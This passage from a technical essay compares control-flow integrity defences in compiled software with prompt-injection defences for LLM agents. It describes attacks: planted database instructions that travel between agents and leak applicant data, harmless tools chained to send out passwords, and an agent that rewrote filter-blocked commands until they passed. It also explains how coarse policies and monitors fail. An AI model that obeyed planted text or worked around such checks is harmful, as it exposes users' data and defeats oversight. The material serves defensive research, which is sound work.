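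CFI also stops the program after a violation, whereas Progent normally lets the agent continue. The user's task may then still succeed, but a misled model can try other calls.

### What reaches the planner

All the designs that fix a plan assume that the planner reads only trusted text. Users can break this assumption by accident, for example by pasting text from an attacker's website into a request. Tool descriptions can also break it, because SPA's planner normally reads the descriptions of installed tools, and a malicious one can influence the plan. SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the planner. In this mode, a model first invents descriptions of the tools that the request seems to need, the planner uses those, and the software then looks for real tools that match.

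Systems with several agents have a further problem, because one agent's output can become another agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no tool policies. One agent was the orchestrator, a role that ordinary software fills in the dual-model pattern. It could call a second agent that queried a database and a third that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' information on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside email address.

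The attack did not change the first two agents' plans. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step to email the outside address. Every agent followed its own plan, but the system as a whole did something that was not in any trusted instruction.

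This resembles a problem Abadi and colleagues acknowledged with programs that generate code while they run. The notification agent's plan didn't exist until the orchestrator's message arrived, so nobody could have set it in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data without seeing it. This restores their version of control-flow integrity for the whole system, though branch steering remains possible.

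### What other systems enforce under similar names

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites CFI as its inspiration, but its software doesn't control the order of tool calls. The software divides a prompt into four parts and ranks them: system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then retrieved documents. It searches the lower-ranked parts for suspicious phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and for text that imitates a higher-ranked part. It then passes the prompt on, removes the imitation or blocks the request.

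The paper describes CFI as an inspiration, not a direct theoretical transfer, and acknowledges that its final stage matches patterns instead of fully interpreting meaning. A reworded instruction that matches none of the patterns can therefore get through, which makes this stage a content filter and not a guardrail in the sense used here.

Other systems use control-flow graphs for different purposes. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes software that builds graphs from a record of the agent's run, showing the order of its actions and how data moved between them, and then applies security rules to those graphs. These graphs describe what an agent has done, whereas a CFI graph lists what a program may do. *AgentFlow* (2026) is closer to the preparatory stage of CFI, because its software derives a graph from an agent program's source code before the agent runs. The software analyzes the graph, for example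 to find risky routes from prompts to tools, but doesn't block calls at run time.

Two other systems focus more on data than on the path. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels what the planner has read and checks each tool call against those labels. Santos-Grueiro's system separately checks the authority for a call's protected fields, for the effect of any content such as a shell command, and for making the call at all. It also tracks influence that tracing copied text would miss. For example, if a stranger's text prompted the model to choose a tool, the system treats that choice as untrusted even if the tool's name came from a trusted list.

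*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that CaMeL, Progent and a similar system called DRIFT constrain tool calls but don't protect the model's judgement. If a user asks only whether an invoice looks genuine, a sentence planted in the invoice could persuade the model to answer yes, even if the agent needs no payment tool and follows its plan perfectly.

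## Can harm be assembled from parts that are each permitted?

To take over a program through a buffer overflow, an attacker has to divert it from its normal path and then give it something harmful to run. CFI restricts the diversion. An older defence instead tried to ensure that there was nothing harmful to run.

### Keeping out new code

In early attacks, the harmful part was new machine code that arrived in the same input as the overflow. W^X, short for "write xor execute", prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable. An attacker can still put machine code in a buffer and point a return address at it, but the processor raises an exception instead of running it. The CFI proof assumes non-writable code and non-executable data, and W^X provides both.

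*Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, traces how the rule spread. In 1998 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a patch that made the stack non-executable, and the PaX project later brought full W^X to Linux. Intel and AMD changed their processors to support it, and Microsoft included it in Windows XP Service Pack 2.

By then attackers could get around it by making the program run code it already contained. Solar Designer had suggested this too, in 1997. Attackers usually targeted the standard C library, libc, because nearly every Unix program loads it and it includes functions that make system calls. By arranging values on the stack, an attacker could make the program call any of these functions with any arguments. By 2001 several people had shown how to call one function after another. W^X doesn't stop these return-into-libc attacks, because the library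 is supposed to be executable.

Roemer and colleagues guess at why W^X spread anyway. Its supporters may have thought it would at least make attacks harder. The known attacks may have looked limited because they made a fixed sequence of calls without branching. Some people may also have expected that removing the most useful functions from the library would weaken attackers.

### Programs made from fragments

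*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker can use short sequences of existing instructions instead of whole functions. In this technique, called return-oriented programming (ROP), the sequences are known as gadgets, and each ends in a return. A return takes its destination from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can choose which gadget runs after each one.

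Each gadget does one small task, such as loading a value from memory, combining two numbers, or choosing between two ways to continue. With enough of them, an attacker can carry out any computation that an ordinary program could, without adding any code.

Large libraries contain enough gadgets because functions end in returns, and the few instructions before a return, typically two to five, are often useful. Roemer and colleagues found more than 4,000 returns in the Solaris C library, which is about 1.3 megabytes. On x86 processors, unintended instructions hidden inside longer ones supply even more gadgets. SPARC processors don't allow jumps into the middle of an instruction, but the researchers found a complete set of gadgets there too. Removing dangerous functions from the library therefore doesn't help much, since the attacker can use the ends of harmless ones.

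Most attackers didn't need the full theoretical result. On many systems, they could use a short return-into-libc attack to turn off the protection for part of memory, then run injected code as before. According to Roemer and colleagues, ROP's full power mattered in practice on systems where nobody could turn the protection off, such as the iPhone and one model of voting machine.

### Watching for returns

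ROP originally defeated W^X. It is easy to mistake for an attack on CFI, partly because researchers later used forms of it against loose versions of CFI. Abadi and colleagues had published CFI two years before ROP appeared, and their design blocks an ordinary chain of gadgets because each return must go back to its caller. Roemer and colleagues recommended CFI as a defence and called for wider adoption.

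Other researchers tried to stop ROP by monitoring returns. Some defences looked for returns that came too often, while others checked that each return matched the most recent call, as a shadow stack does.

These defences failed against attacks that used no returns. *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* (Checkoway, Davi and colleagues, 2010) identified other instruction sequences that behave like a return, and showed that large libraries on Linux and Android contained enough of them for arbitrary computation. *Jump-Oriented Programming* (Bletsch, Jiang and Freeh, 2010) introduced another form of code reuse that doesn't depend on returns. A shadow stack alone can't stop such attacks. The 2005 CFI design also checked calls through pointers and computed jumps, so an attacker couldn't avoid its checks just by giving up returns.

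Roemer and colleagues conclude that keeping malicious code out of a program does not prevent malicious computation. W^X controls which memory a program may run as code, and it correctly allows every gadget. The harm comes from the order in which the gadgets run and the data they use, so inspecting them one at a time won't reveal it.

### Harmless tools in a harmful order

An AI agent's tools can combine in a similar way. *AGATE* (2026) describes a compositional attack as one that spreads a harmful effect over several operations, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Each operation may be legitimate, but whether the combination does harm depends on their order, their arguments and what the user authorised.

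*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explicitly makes the comparison with ROP. In its main example, one tool with no network access checks a project's settings files and writes a report to disk. Another tool sends a summary file to a team's web address but isn't permitted to read files containing passwords. If the agent runs the first tool on a file with passwords in it and then gives the report to the second, the passwords leave the company.

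Whole tools are more like the library functions used in return-into-libc than like gadgets, because each tool does a complete job that its maker intended, and a defender can remove it. Shah and Kathrotia tested eight kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, overwritten databases and weakened encryption. They don't show that tools can be combined to do anything at all, as Shacham did for gadgets.

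The benchmark has 360 attack tasks and 200 ordinary ones. Five scanners that examine tools individually flagged none of the 32 tools used in the attacks. The scanners were right about each tool, because each was harmless on its own, but they did not check combinations. The same 32 tools also appeared in 100 of the ordinary tasks, so a scanner that rejected them would have blocked legitimate work.

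The researchers then ran the attacks on three generations of Google's Gemini Flash models without a defence. From oldest to newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.9% of the attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash 79.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.5%. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the rise to better planning and recovery from errors. In ROP the attacker must find the gadgets and work out how to connect them, whereas here the agent does much of that work. Three models from one family are too few to establish a general rule, but the trend gives no reason to expect more capable agents to be safer from these attacks.

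Shah and Kathrotia's own defence, CompGuard, gives each tool temporary permissions and removes them when the tool finishes. It also records where sensitive data has gone, so it can allow a tool to post test results but stop the same tool from posting a password. The operating system enforces the limits on files and network connections. CompGuard blocked every attack that reached a forbidden action, although two of them left a trace before it stopped them. The agent solved 98 of 100 ordinary developer tasks with CompGuard, up from 91 without it, mainly because fewer runs timed out.

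A simpler filter that checked only the text of commands did much worse than CompGuard. Attacks still succeeded 66.9% of the time, averaged over the eight kinds of harm, compared with 79.6% without a defence. In one category, the agent read the filter's error messages and rewrote blocked commands until they passed. Successful attacks there rose from 17 to 19 out of 30, so the filter may have helped the attacker, but the difference is too small to be sure. The same researchers built CompGuard and the benchmark, and they don't report any attacks designed to defeat CompGuard.

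### Who is the attacker?

Shah and Kathrotia assume that the developer who uses the agent is trustworthy. Their attacker either plants text in files and issue descriptions or writes a work order that looks routine, which the developer then pastes into the agent. They list only 30 of the 360 attacks as prompt injection, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 19 of those 30.

Several other studies of tool chains assume a hostile user instead. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to compress an important document, delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and then free up space by deleting all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they destroy both copies of the document. The paper also cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which the attackers split their attack into small, innocent-looking tasks.

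Across 483 cases and eight models, the *STAC* attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. That figure overstates what chaining alone achieves. The earlier steps were already written into the conversation history, so the tested agent had to take only the last one. On a subset of 390 cases, asking for the harmful result in one message worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The attacker also knew all about the agent's tools and data. In a test on real tools, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, the success rate fell to 35.5%.

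*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attacker. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five types of attack that develop over many steps. In tool chaining, a hostile user leads the agent through a series of harmless-looking calls, adjusting each message to the agent's replies. In task injection, an outsider plants text that connects the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps. For example, if the agent adds a calendar event and then searches the user's email, sending a message might seem a natural next step.

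| Model | Tool chaining by a hostile user | Task injection through planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. In the table, no planted-text attack of this type worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most attacks by hostile users did. Intermediate steps make planted text more effective against some models. Against GPT-5.1, a single planted command worked 2.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the longer attack.

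Jiang and colleagues tested only defences such as safety reminders and text classifiers, not fixed plans. A plan made from the user's request would help little against a hostile user anyway, because the attacker would be instructing the planner. Protection would have to come from rules that the user can't change, such as a company's limit on payments.

### What a fixed plan can prevent

A fixed plan limits how planted text can make an agent combine tools. If the plan is only to check a settings file, the text can't make the agent send the report anywhere. Neither Shah and Kathrotia nor Jiang and colleagues tested an agent with this protection, so their high success rates are weak evidence of how well it works.

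The work orders are a harder case, because the developer pastes them into the request that the planner trusts. If a ticket asks for a settings check and a summary sent to an outside address, the harmful chain becomes part of the plan. An agent could still stop the leak by tracking the passwords, as CompGuard does, but the plan alone would not stop it.

Separate plans can also combine to cause harm, even when each part is permitted. In a published example, Peters-Gill and colleagues' three plan-constrained CaMeL agents leaked the job applicants' information, although the leak required an instruction to pass from one agent's data into another's request.

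Rules that check each call separately leave a wider gap. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a cap on each payment. Several payments can each stay under the cap and still add up to more than the user meant to spend. Trident, the system the paper introduces, therefore uses rules that keep track of earlier calls, so they can limit the number and order of calls and compare a new call with values from earlier ones.

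### When the steps are unknown

A fixed plan works only if the planner can list the steps, or at least the possible branches, before the agent reads anything. *Trident* distinguishes requests by how much of the task depends on outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" doesn't depend on any. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the email's sender and subject, but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions.

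Many technical tasks that don't involve email also can't be fully planned in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The service has moved to a new address, so the planned call fails. An agent that can't change its plan may repeat the same call forever. Debugging is even harder to plan, because the right repair depends on the errors in the log, and each repair can produce a new error.

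A planner could add branches for likely failures, but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list them all. If the agent can write a new plan instead, the text that prompted the change can influence the new plan. The defender then has to distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones, which is the problem a fixed plan was supposed to avoid.

Early test results hid much of this difficulty. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for planted-text attacks, has 97 user tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six that require the agent to plan as it goes. *Trident*, using a broader definition, counts 20 that depend on data the agent reads. By either count, an agent can do well on most of the benchmark with a plan made in advance.

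*AgentDyn* therefore contains 60 tasks that require the agent to plan as it works, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside material. The table shows results with GPT-4o, an older model that is still useful for comparing the defences.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
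| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Tool Filter removes every tool that the user's request doesn't seem to need, much as the maintainers of a software library might remove dangerous functions. It often removed tools that the agent needed later. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models, so we can't tell from its perfect security score how it would perform while doing useful work. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but lets a model approve departures from it, kept more of the agent's usefulness. Progent's rules became less accurate when there were many tools, and over a long task they eventually blocked almost everything useful.

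*Trident* found a similar pattern on its own benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to outside content. Using GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, and no attack succeeded. The failures also had causes other than the fixed plan. In 574 runs, CaMeL's data policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the plan needed.

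Progent completed far more of these tasks, but planted text can influence its rule updates. When the researchers approved every update, which is the default in Progent's own evaluation, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Trident tries to allow new plans while still leaving untrusted text to a quarantined model. The planner can ask that model questions that have a limited set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The planner sees the answer, and the software counts how much information it carries. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit. If *β* is the limit on these answers and *σ* is the limit on other signals an attacker can cause, such as failed calls, then with everything else held fixed the attacker can choose among at most

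2^(*β* + *σ*)

visible courses of action. The authors proved this bound and checked the proof by computer.

The bound limits how many courses of action the attacker can choose from, but not how harmful they are. It is also loose at the levels the tasks required. The median run used between 19 and 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 possibilities. In the main tests, the limits were set too high to have any effect. The paper attributes the results to hiding the text, the rules on tool calls and the user's review of risky actions.

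Under attack, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of runs, depending on the model. If the user approved everything, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks were on tasks in which the actions depended on the content. On the three tasks like "do what Jane's email says", the attack success rate rose to between 13.9% and 27.8%.

No attack on this benchmark succeeded when the researchers assumed the user would reject every request showing the attacker's call. Real users may find that difficult, because an instruction added to Jane's email can look like one more thing she wants done, and the user has already told the agent to do what the email says.

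## What happens when the policy permits more than the task needs?

The 2005 CFI design, with its shadow stack, stops ordinary ROP. But researchers who later tried to protect everyday commercial software found the full design hard to apply. Several settled for a coarse-grained policy, which permits many more transfers than the program needs. They merged labels, so their checks could no longer distinguish destinations that the original design kept apart.

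### Why designers merged labels

One problem was that companies usually sell programs as machine code, without the source code or debugging records that would help an analyst work out where each pointer can lead. *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues) describes a perfect control-flow graph as out of reach in many such cases. If part of a program passes a third comparison function to `sort` and the analysis misses it, CFI will stop the program at a legitimate call. Giving every function the same label would let the call through.

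Machine code also doesn't always pair calls with returns. Zhang and Sekar's *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries* lists several exceptions that they had to allow for in Linux software. A program that switches between threads may put a function's address on the stack and use a return instruction to jump there. When a C++ program handles an error, a return may lead back to the calling function but not to the point just after the call. The callers of a shared library vary from program to program, so an analyst who looks at the library alone can't tell where its functions should return.

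The other problem was speed. A shadow stack adds to CFI's overhead, and separate labels can add work at each check. In Göktaş and colleagues' version of the sorting program, the two comparison functions have different labels, so the program may have to check for both labels before each call, rather than for a single shared one.

### What bin-CFI and CCFIR allowed

Zhang and Sekar's system, bin-CFI, uses two labels, one for indirect calls and one for returns and computed jumps. It works without source code, so it searches the program's code and data for any number that could be the address of an instruction. An indirect call may go to any address found this way or to any function that a library offers to other programs. A return or computed jump may go to any address from the search, to the point after any call, or to any error handler. Returns are allowed this many destinations because bin-CFI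 can't easily tell an ordinary return from one that switches threads.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2013) introduced CCFIR, a similar system for Windows programs, in *Practical Control Flow Integrity & Randomization for Binary Executables*. It uses three labels. The first lets indirect calls and computed jumps enter any function on a list of legal targets, except those the designers class as security-sensitive, such as a function that changes memory permissions. The second lets an ordinary function return to the point after any call in an ordinary function. The third marks return points inside sensitive functions, and only sensitive functions may return to them.

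Applied to the sort2 program, these rules add many transfers that its graph doesn't contain.

| Indirect transfer | Labels 17, 23 and 55 | CCFIR | bin-CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort calls its comparison function | lt or gt | Any listed function that isn't sensitive | Any function the search found or a library offers |
| lt or gt returns | The point in sort after the comparison | The point after any call in an ordinary function | The point after any call, any error handler, or any address the search found, including the start of lt |
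| sort returns | Either return point in sort2 | The point after any call in an ordinary function | The same as for lt and gt |

Under either system, lt could return straight to sort2 and abandon sort halfway through a list. Sort could also return into itself, to the point just after a comparison. In a larger program, the labels also let sort's comparison call reach code that has nothing to do with sorting, such as a function that saves files, if the program uses that function's address. A shadow stack would block the extra returns, but neither system has one.

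In exchange, both systems were fast. bin-CFI slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by about 8.5%, and CCFIR slowed an older set by 3.6%. Their published security results also looked strong. Zhang and Sekar calculated that bin-CFI removes about 99% of possible destinations, and Zhang and colleagues reported that CCFIR eliminates every ROP gadget.

### The attacks of 2014

In 2014 three research groups showed that the destinations CFI still allowed were enough for an attack. Göktaş and colleagues studied the original CFI, bin-CFI and CCFIR. They built an attack that obeyed CCFIR's rules, the strictest of the three, although they modelled those rules instead of running CCFIR. CFI blocks more than 98% of possible destinations if every byte of a program's code counts as one. Using only the destinations that were still allowed, the attack took control of Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7,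 even with non-executable data and a randomised memory layout turned on.

The permitted destinations are mostly the starts of functions and the points after calls. Gadgets that begin there are harder to combine because they tend to be longer than usual and have more unwanted side effects, but there are many of them. Göktaş and colleagues excluded gadgets that contained a branch and still counted about 296,000 that began after a call in Internet Explorer 9 and its libraries, and another 18,000 that began at the start of a function.

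CCFIR's ban on sensitive functions also had a gap. Ordinary functions call the sensitive ones directly, and CFI doesn't check direct calls, so an attacker could reach a sensitive function through a permitted one. These routes were much rarer than gadgets in general, and the researchers thought a future defence might remove them. They concluded more broadly that any extra transfer in the graph may help an attacker, and that analysing a program before it runs may never be precise enough without information gathered while it runs, such as a shadow stack.

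Combining several loose policies didn't solve the problem either. In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) examined bin-CFI and four defences that look for signs of ROP: kBouncer, ROPecker, ROPGuard and Microsoft's EMET 4.1. kBouncer, for instance, inspects the last 16 indirect transfers whenever the program calls certain Windows functions. It requires every return among them to have landed just after some call, and stops the program if it detects too many short fragments of code in a row.

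Davi and colleagues took the strictest rule from each of the five defences and assumed that a single system enforced them all continuously. One 848-kilobyte library, which nearly every major Windows program loads, still contained enough permitted gadgets for arbitrary computation. The researchers also adapted existing attacks on Adobe Reader and MPlayer to bypass the combined policy. They left out CCFIR's ban on sensitive functions, partly because Göktaş and colleagues had already found a way around it.

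Stricter limits on short fragments would have flagged legitimate programs, which also run many of them. When Davi and colleagues widened the definition of "short", they found that each benchmark program ran more than ten such fragments in a row about 20,000 times during normal execution. A defence with that setting would have raised a false alarm each time.

Carlini and Wagner (2014), in *ROP is Still Dangerous*, tested kBouncer and ROPecker, focusing on the rule that a return must land just after some call. Only about 6% of gadgets begin at such a point, but all ten programs they analysed, each at least 70 kilobytes, contained enough of them for an attack without using any outside library. They also took four real attacks that kBouncer had been shown to stop and modified them to evade it. Each modification took less than half a day once they had the original attack working.

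Their results don't apply to shadow stacks, which check each return against its own call. Carlini and Wagner advise that anyone who builds a defence around one feature of ROP should show that attackers need that feature. Existing attacks landed in unusual places and used short fragments, but attackers could change both.

Imprecise analysis still leaves indirect calls and jumps weakly protected in many control-flow integrity defences for compiled software, according to *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

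### Checking that a call is "related to" the task

In a system of several agents, one agent often passes work to another. Some defences, including LlamaFirewall, check whether each handover is "related to" the user's objective and "likely to further" it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* reports attacks that got past such checks even when advanced language models did the checking.

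The paper attributes the problem to vague definitions of what counts as aligned with the objective and to the checker's partial view of what is going on. It also argues that safety and usefulness conflict in these systems. A checker that requires a close connection to the user's request will block helpful steps that nobody foresaw, while one that accepts a distant connection gives an attacker wide latitude.

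Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a leak of job applicants' information that shows how little a test of relatedness to the user's task may rule out. The email to an outside address is clearly related to the task, since it uses the same data and the same kind of action. It is wrong because of its recipient, which the test may not examine closely enough.

A rule that permits any handover related to the task has the same weakness as the rule Carlini and Wagner defeated, which permitted any return that lands after a call. Legitimate handovers and returns satisfy these rules, but harmful ones can too.

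The comparison is imperfect because a language model judges whether a handover is related. An attack may succeed because the model misjudges the handover, even if the rule is reasonable. The published attacks are partly evidence against screening by models, so they are not a clean test of what happens when ordinary code enforces a loose policy.

ControlValve, the replacement the paper proposes, relies less on general judgement. It enforces a graph of permitted control flow and generates rules for each call to an agent, based on the context and without worked examples. It also follows the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its job requires.

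ControlValve needs both the graph and the rules. In the job applicants' case, the graph would have to let the orchestrator call the notification agent, because the user asked for a notification. Only a rule limiting that call, such as by who may receive the message, could block the outside email. How tightly ControlValve restricts agents in practice therefore depends heavily on how specific the generated rules are.

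Shi and colleagues provide a cleaner example of a loose policy. They compared Progent with Tool Filter, the defence that removes tools the request doesn't seem to need. Tool Filter ignores the arguments of a call, so it must either remove a tool completely, which can make the user's task impossible, or leave it available for any purpose, including the attacker's. In their tests on AgentDojo, this caused more failed tasks and more successful attacks than Progent's rules did. The cause and the result are the same as in bin-CFI, whose check also can't separate the needed action from others of its kind.

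### Policies written for one request

Progent's policies can be more specific because they also cover the arguments of tool calls. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent may read emails only by requesting the 20 most recent. They used AgentDojo to test how well a model can write such rules and whether later updates make them worse. GPT-4o, an older model, both ran the agent and wrote the policy.

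| How the policy was handled | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| Written from the request and never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated during the task, with every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Reviewed by a careful person, including every change that widened it | 0% |

The second row suggests that a model can write a fairly precise policy from the request alone. Shi and colleagues explain that many of the benchmark's requests state their goals clearly. But attack success rate measures precision only indirectly, because a policy could allow much that the task doesn't need and still score well if none of the test attacks used it. The researchers also allowed every non-sensitive, read-only tool for all requests, so some of the looseness was deliberate.

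Policy updates might make matters worse, because the model that proposes them has read material from outsiders. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to relax the rules. Progent splits the decision into two prompts and leaves the tool's result out of the first, which decides whether an update may be needed. But the second prompt includes the result, so in the paper's view the defence still depends on the model to filter out malicious instructions.

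In Shi and colleagues' tests, updates helped on balance. Only 6% widened the policy, and the rest narrowed it or left it unchanged. Automatically refusing the wider policies made the agent slightly safer than automatically accepting them. Progent's solver flags every wider policy, which addresses part of the criticism unless the approver accepts them all.

Shi and colleagues therefore used automatic approval to test attacks on the update process. In some of the planted text, they instructed the policy-writing model to permit the tools the attack needed. They also searched automatically for effective attacks. Both approaches raised the success rate only marginally, at most.

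How reassuring these results are depends on the kind of task. Attacks on Progent succeeded far more often in *Trident*'s tests, where most requests left part of the plan to outside content. The policy needs new permissions during the task when the instructions come from an email, but there is little reason to add any when the request already contains them.

The perfect score for human review also deserves some caution, because Shi and colleagues assumed a highly security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any change that added a malicious address. They acknowledge that real users may approve the wrong change or make an ambiguous request.

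On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved an attack tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool and seemed relevant to the request. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two tools apart without already knowing which to trust. When they added this knowledge in handwritten rules, no attack succeeded. The model's policies were loose here because it lacked information, much as bin-CFI's designers lacked source code.

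### Can an agent's policy be tighter than CFI's?

Defenders of agents have an advantage because they can write a policy for a single request, whereas a control-flow graph must cover everything a program might do for any user. If the user says "email Alice an update", the agent needs to send email, but only to Alice. If the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the agent doesn't need to send anything. Using one policy for both requests would leave the email tool open to attack during the summary, and using a separate policy for each avoids this.

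Speed is also less of a constraint for agents. A program can make millions of indirect transfers in a second, so even a short check on each one adds up. An agent usually waits for a language model between tool calls, and comparing a call with a list of rules takes little time by comparison. Designers of agent policies therefore have no strong reason to merge rules just to make the checks faster.

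Having few tools limits an agent less than it may seem. An agent may have a few dozen tools, compared with the hundreds of thousands of usable gadgets in Internet Explorer, but one payment tool can send money to any account, and one command-line tool can do almost anything on the computer. A policy that lists only tool names is therefore coarse, however short the list. To be precise, it needs rules about arguments, and whoever writes those rules has to know what the arguments should be.

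The missing knowledge about a program exists in the source code or the programmer's design, but a user who asks an agent to "sort out my travel" may not have decided what the agent should be allowed to do. A policy writer must then choose between blocking something the user needs and permitting more than necessary, the same choice that led to merged labels. The kBouncer thresholds and Tool Filter's failed tasks both show that the stricter choice can block legitimate work.

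Information gathered during the task can make a policy tighter, as Göktaş and colleagues recommended for CFI. A shadow stack does this reliably because its entries come from the program's own calls. But an agent often learns the details of its task from emails and web pages that an attacker may have written. A policy based on those details may be precise and still permit the wrong payment, as with the false invoice.

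An agent's policy can be much tighter than bin-CFI's or CCFIR's when the request names the actions and the people involved, and the AgentDojo results support this. The advantage shrinks as the request leaves more to outside content. Even the tightest policy has to permit the task itself. Shi and colleagues excluded from all their tests two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to choose a different hotel from the one it should. Both hotels are legitimate, so a policy that lets the agent pick a hotel must allow either one.

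## Can an attack succeed while every step is permitted?

An attacker who can make a program do its normal work on the wrong data, such as getting a file server to open the wrong file or a login service to admit the wrong person, may never need a control transfer that CFI forbids. Abadi and colleagues conceded this when they introduced CFI, and another group tested such attacks on real servers the same year.

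### Servers taken over through ordinary data

A data-only attack changes a program's data but leaves its code pointers alone. Security researchers knew about such attacks by 2005, but most expected them to be rare against real software. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) suspected that attackers simply had no reason to use them. Overwriting a return address was easier and required less knowledge of the program.

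To find out which programs attackers were likely to target, the researchers went through 126 security advisories from 2000 to 2004. These described 87 memory-corruption bugs, 73 of them in programs that serve remote users. They then chose open-source servers with known bugs, covering file transfer (FTP), web pages (HTTP) and remote login (Telnet and SSH). They found four kinds of data that would be worth changing for an attacker.

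| Kind of data | Example | What happens if an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The user number that an FTP server stores after login | The server keeps administrator privileges it should have given up |
| Configuration | The folder from which a web server may run programs | The server runs a command shell |
| User input | A web address that the server has already checked | The server acts on an address that would have failed the check |
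| Decision-making | A flag that records whether an SSH login succeeded | The server lets in someone with the wrong password |

Each attack gave the attacker the same privileges as a conventional attack on the same bug.

In the SSH case, the server correctly rejected the password. It then checked the flag, which the attacker had already changed, and opened a session. CFI allows this because the server must be able to open sessions for people who log in properly. The researchers switched off a checksum test that would have rejected their malformed message, but someone else had already published an attack that calculated the checksum.

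The web-address attack exploits a gap between checking a value and using it. Abadi and colleagues closed the same gap for jump destinations by copying each destination into a register before checking it. CFI protects only code pointers this way, so a web address in memory can still change after the server has approved it.

These attacks took more thought than overwriting a return address. Chen and colleagues first tried to log in to the FTP server as the administrator without a password. They failed because a client could reach the bug only after logging in, so they had to find a value the server used after login. An attacker has to understand what each value means, and the bug has to occur after the program stores the value and before it uses it. For a widely used server, though, an attacker can do this work once and reuse the result many times.

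### The strictest possible graph

Much of CFI's weakness in practice comes from graphs that permit too many transfers. Carlini and colleagues tested CFI with the best possible static graph. Their policy, fully-precise static CFI, permits a transfer if and only if some harmless run of the program makes it, so removing any more transfers would break the program.

Nobody knows how to build this policy, so the researchers checked by hand that every indirect transfer in their attacks also occurs when the program runs normally. They also assumed a weaker attacker than Abadi and colleagues did, one who can write anything to memory but only at a single moment.

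Some researchers use "data-only attack" more narrowly than most, to mean an attack in which the whole sequence of instructions matches that of some harmless run. For example, if an attacker changes the file name just before the user clicks "save" in Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, Wireshark runs the same instructions as for any other save but overwrites a file of the attacker's choice.

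Control-flow bending is broader. It requires every transfer to be in the graph, but the whole sequence need not match any harmless run. Replacing lt with gt while sort2 sorts list *a* is control-flow bending, because sort normally calls gt only for list *b*. Chen and colleagues' SSH attack also falls outside the narrow definition of data-only, because no harmless run rejects a password and then opens a session.

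No improvement to the graph can stop an attack that is data-only in the narrow sense. Suppose a monitor *M* sees only *t*(*r*), the sequence of instructions in a run *r*, and decides whether to allow it. If an attack and an honest run have the same sequence, then

*t*(attack) = *t*(honest), so *M*(*t*(attack)) = *M*(*t*(honest))

If two sequences of steps are identical, the monitor must allow both or stop both. This is also true if it uses the rules about a program's history that Abadi and colleagues suggested. Those rules could still catch some control-flow bending, because a bent sequence may look wrong as a whole.

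Carlini and colleagues examined six programs. The table shows whether each program's known bug let an attacker control memory under fully-precise static CFI, and whether an attacker with that control could run arbitrary code. Running arbitrary code here means using all of the program's permissions.

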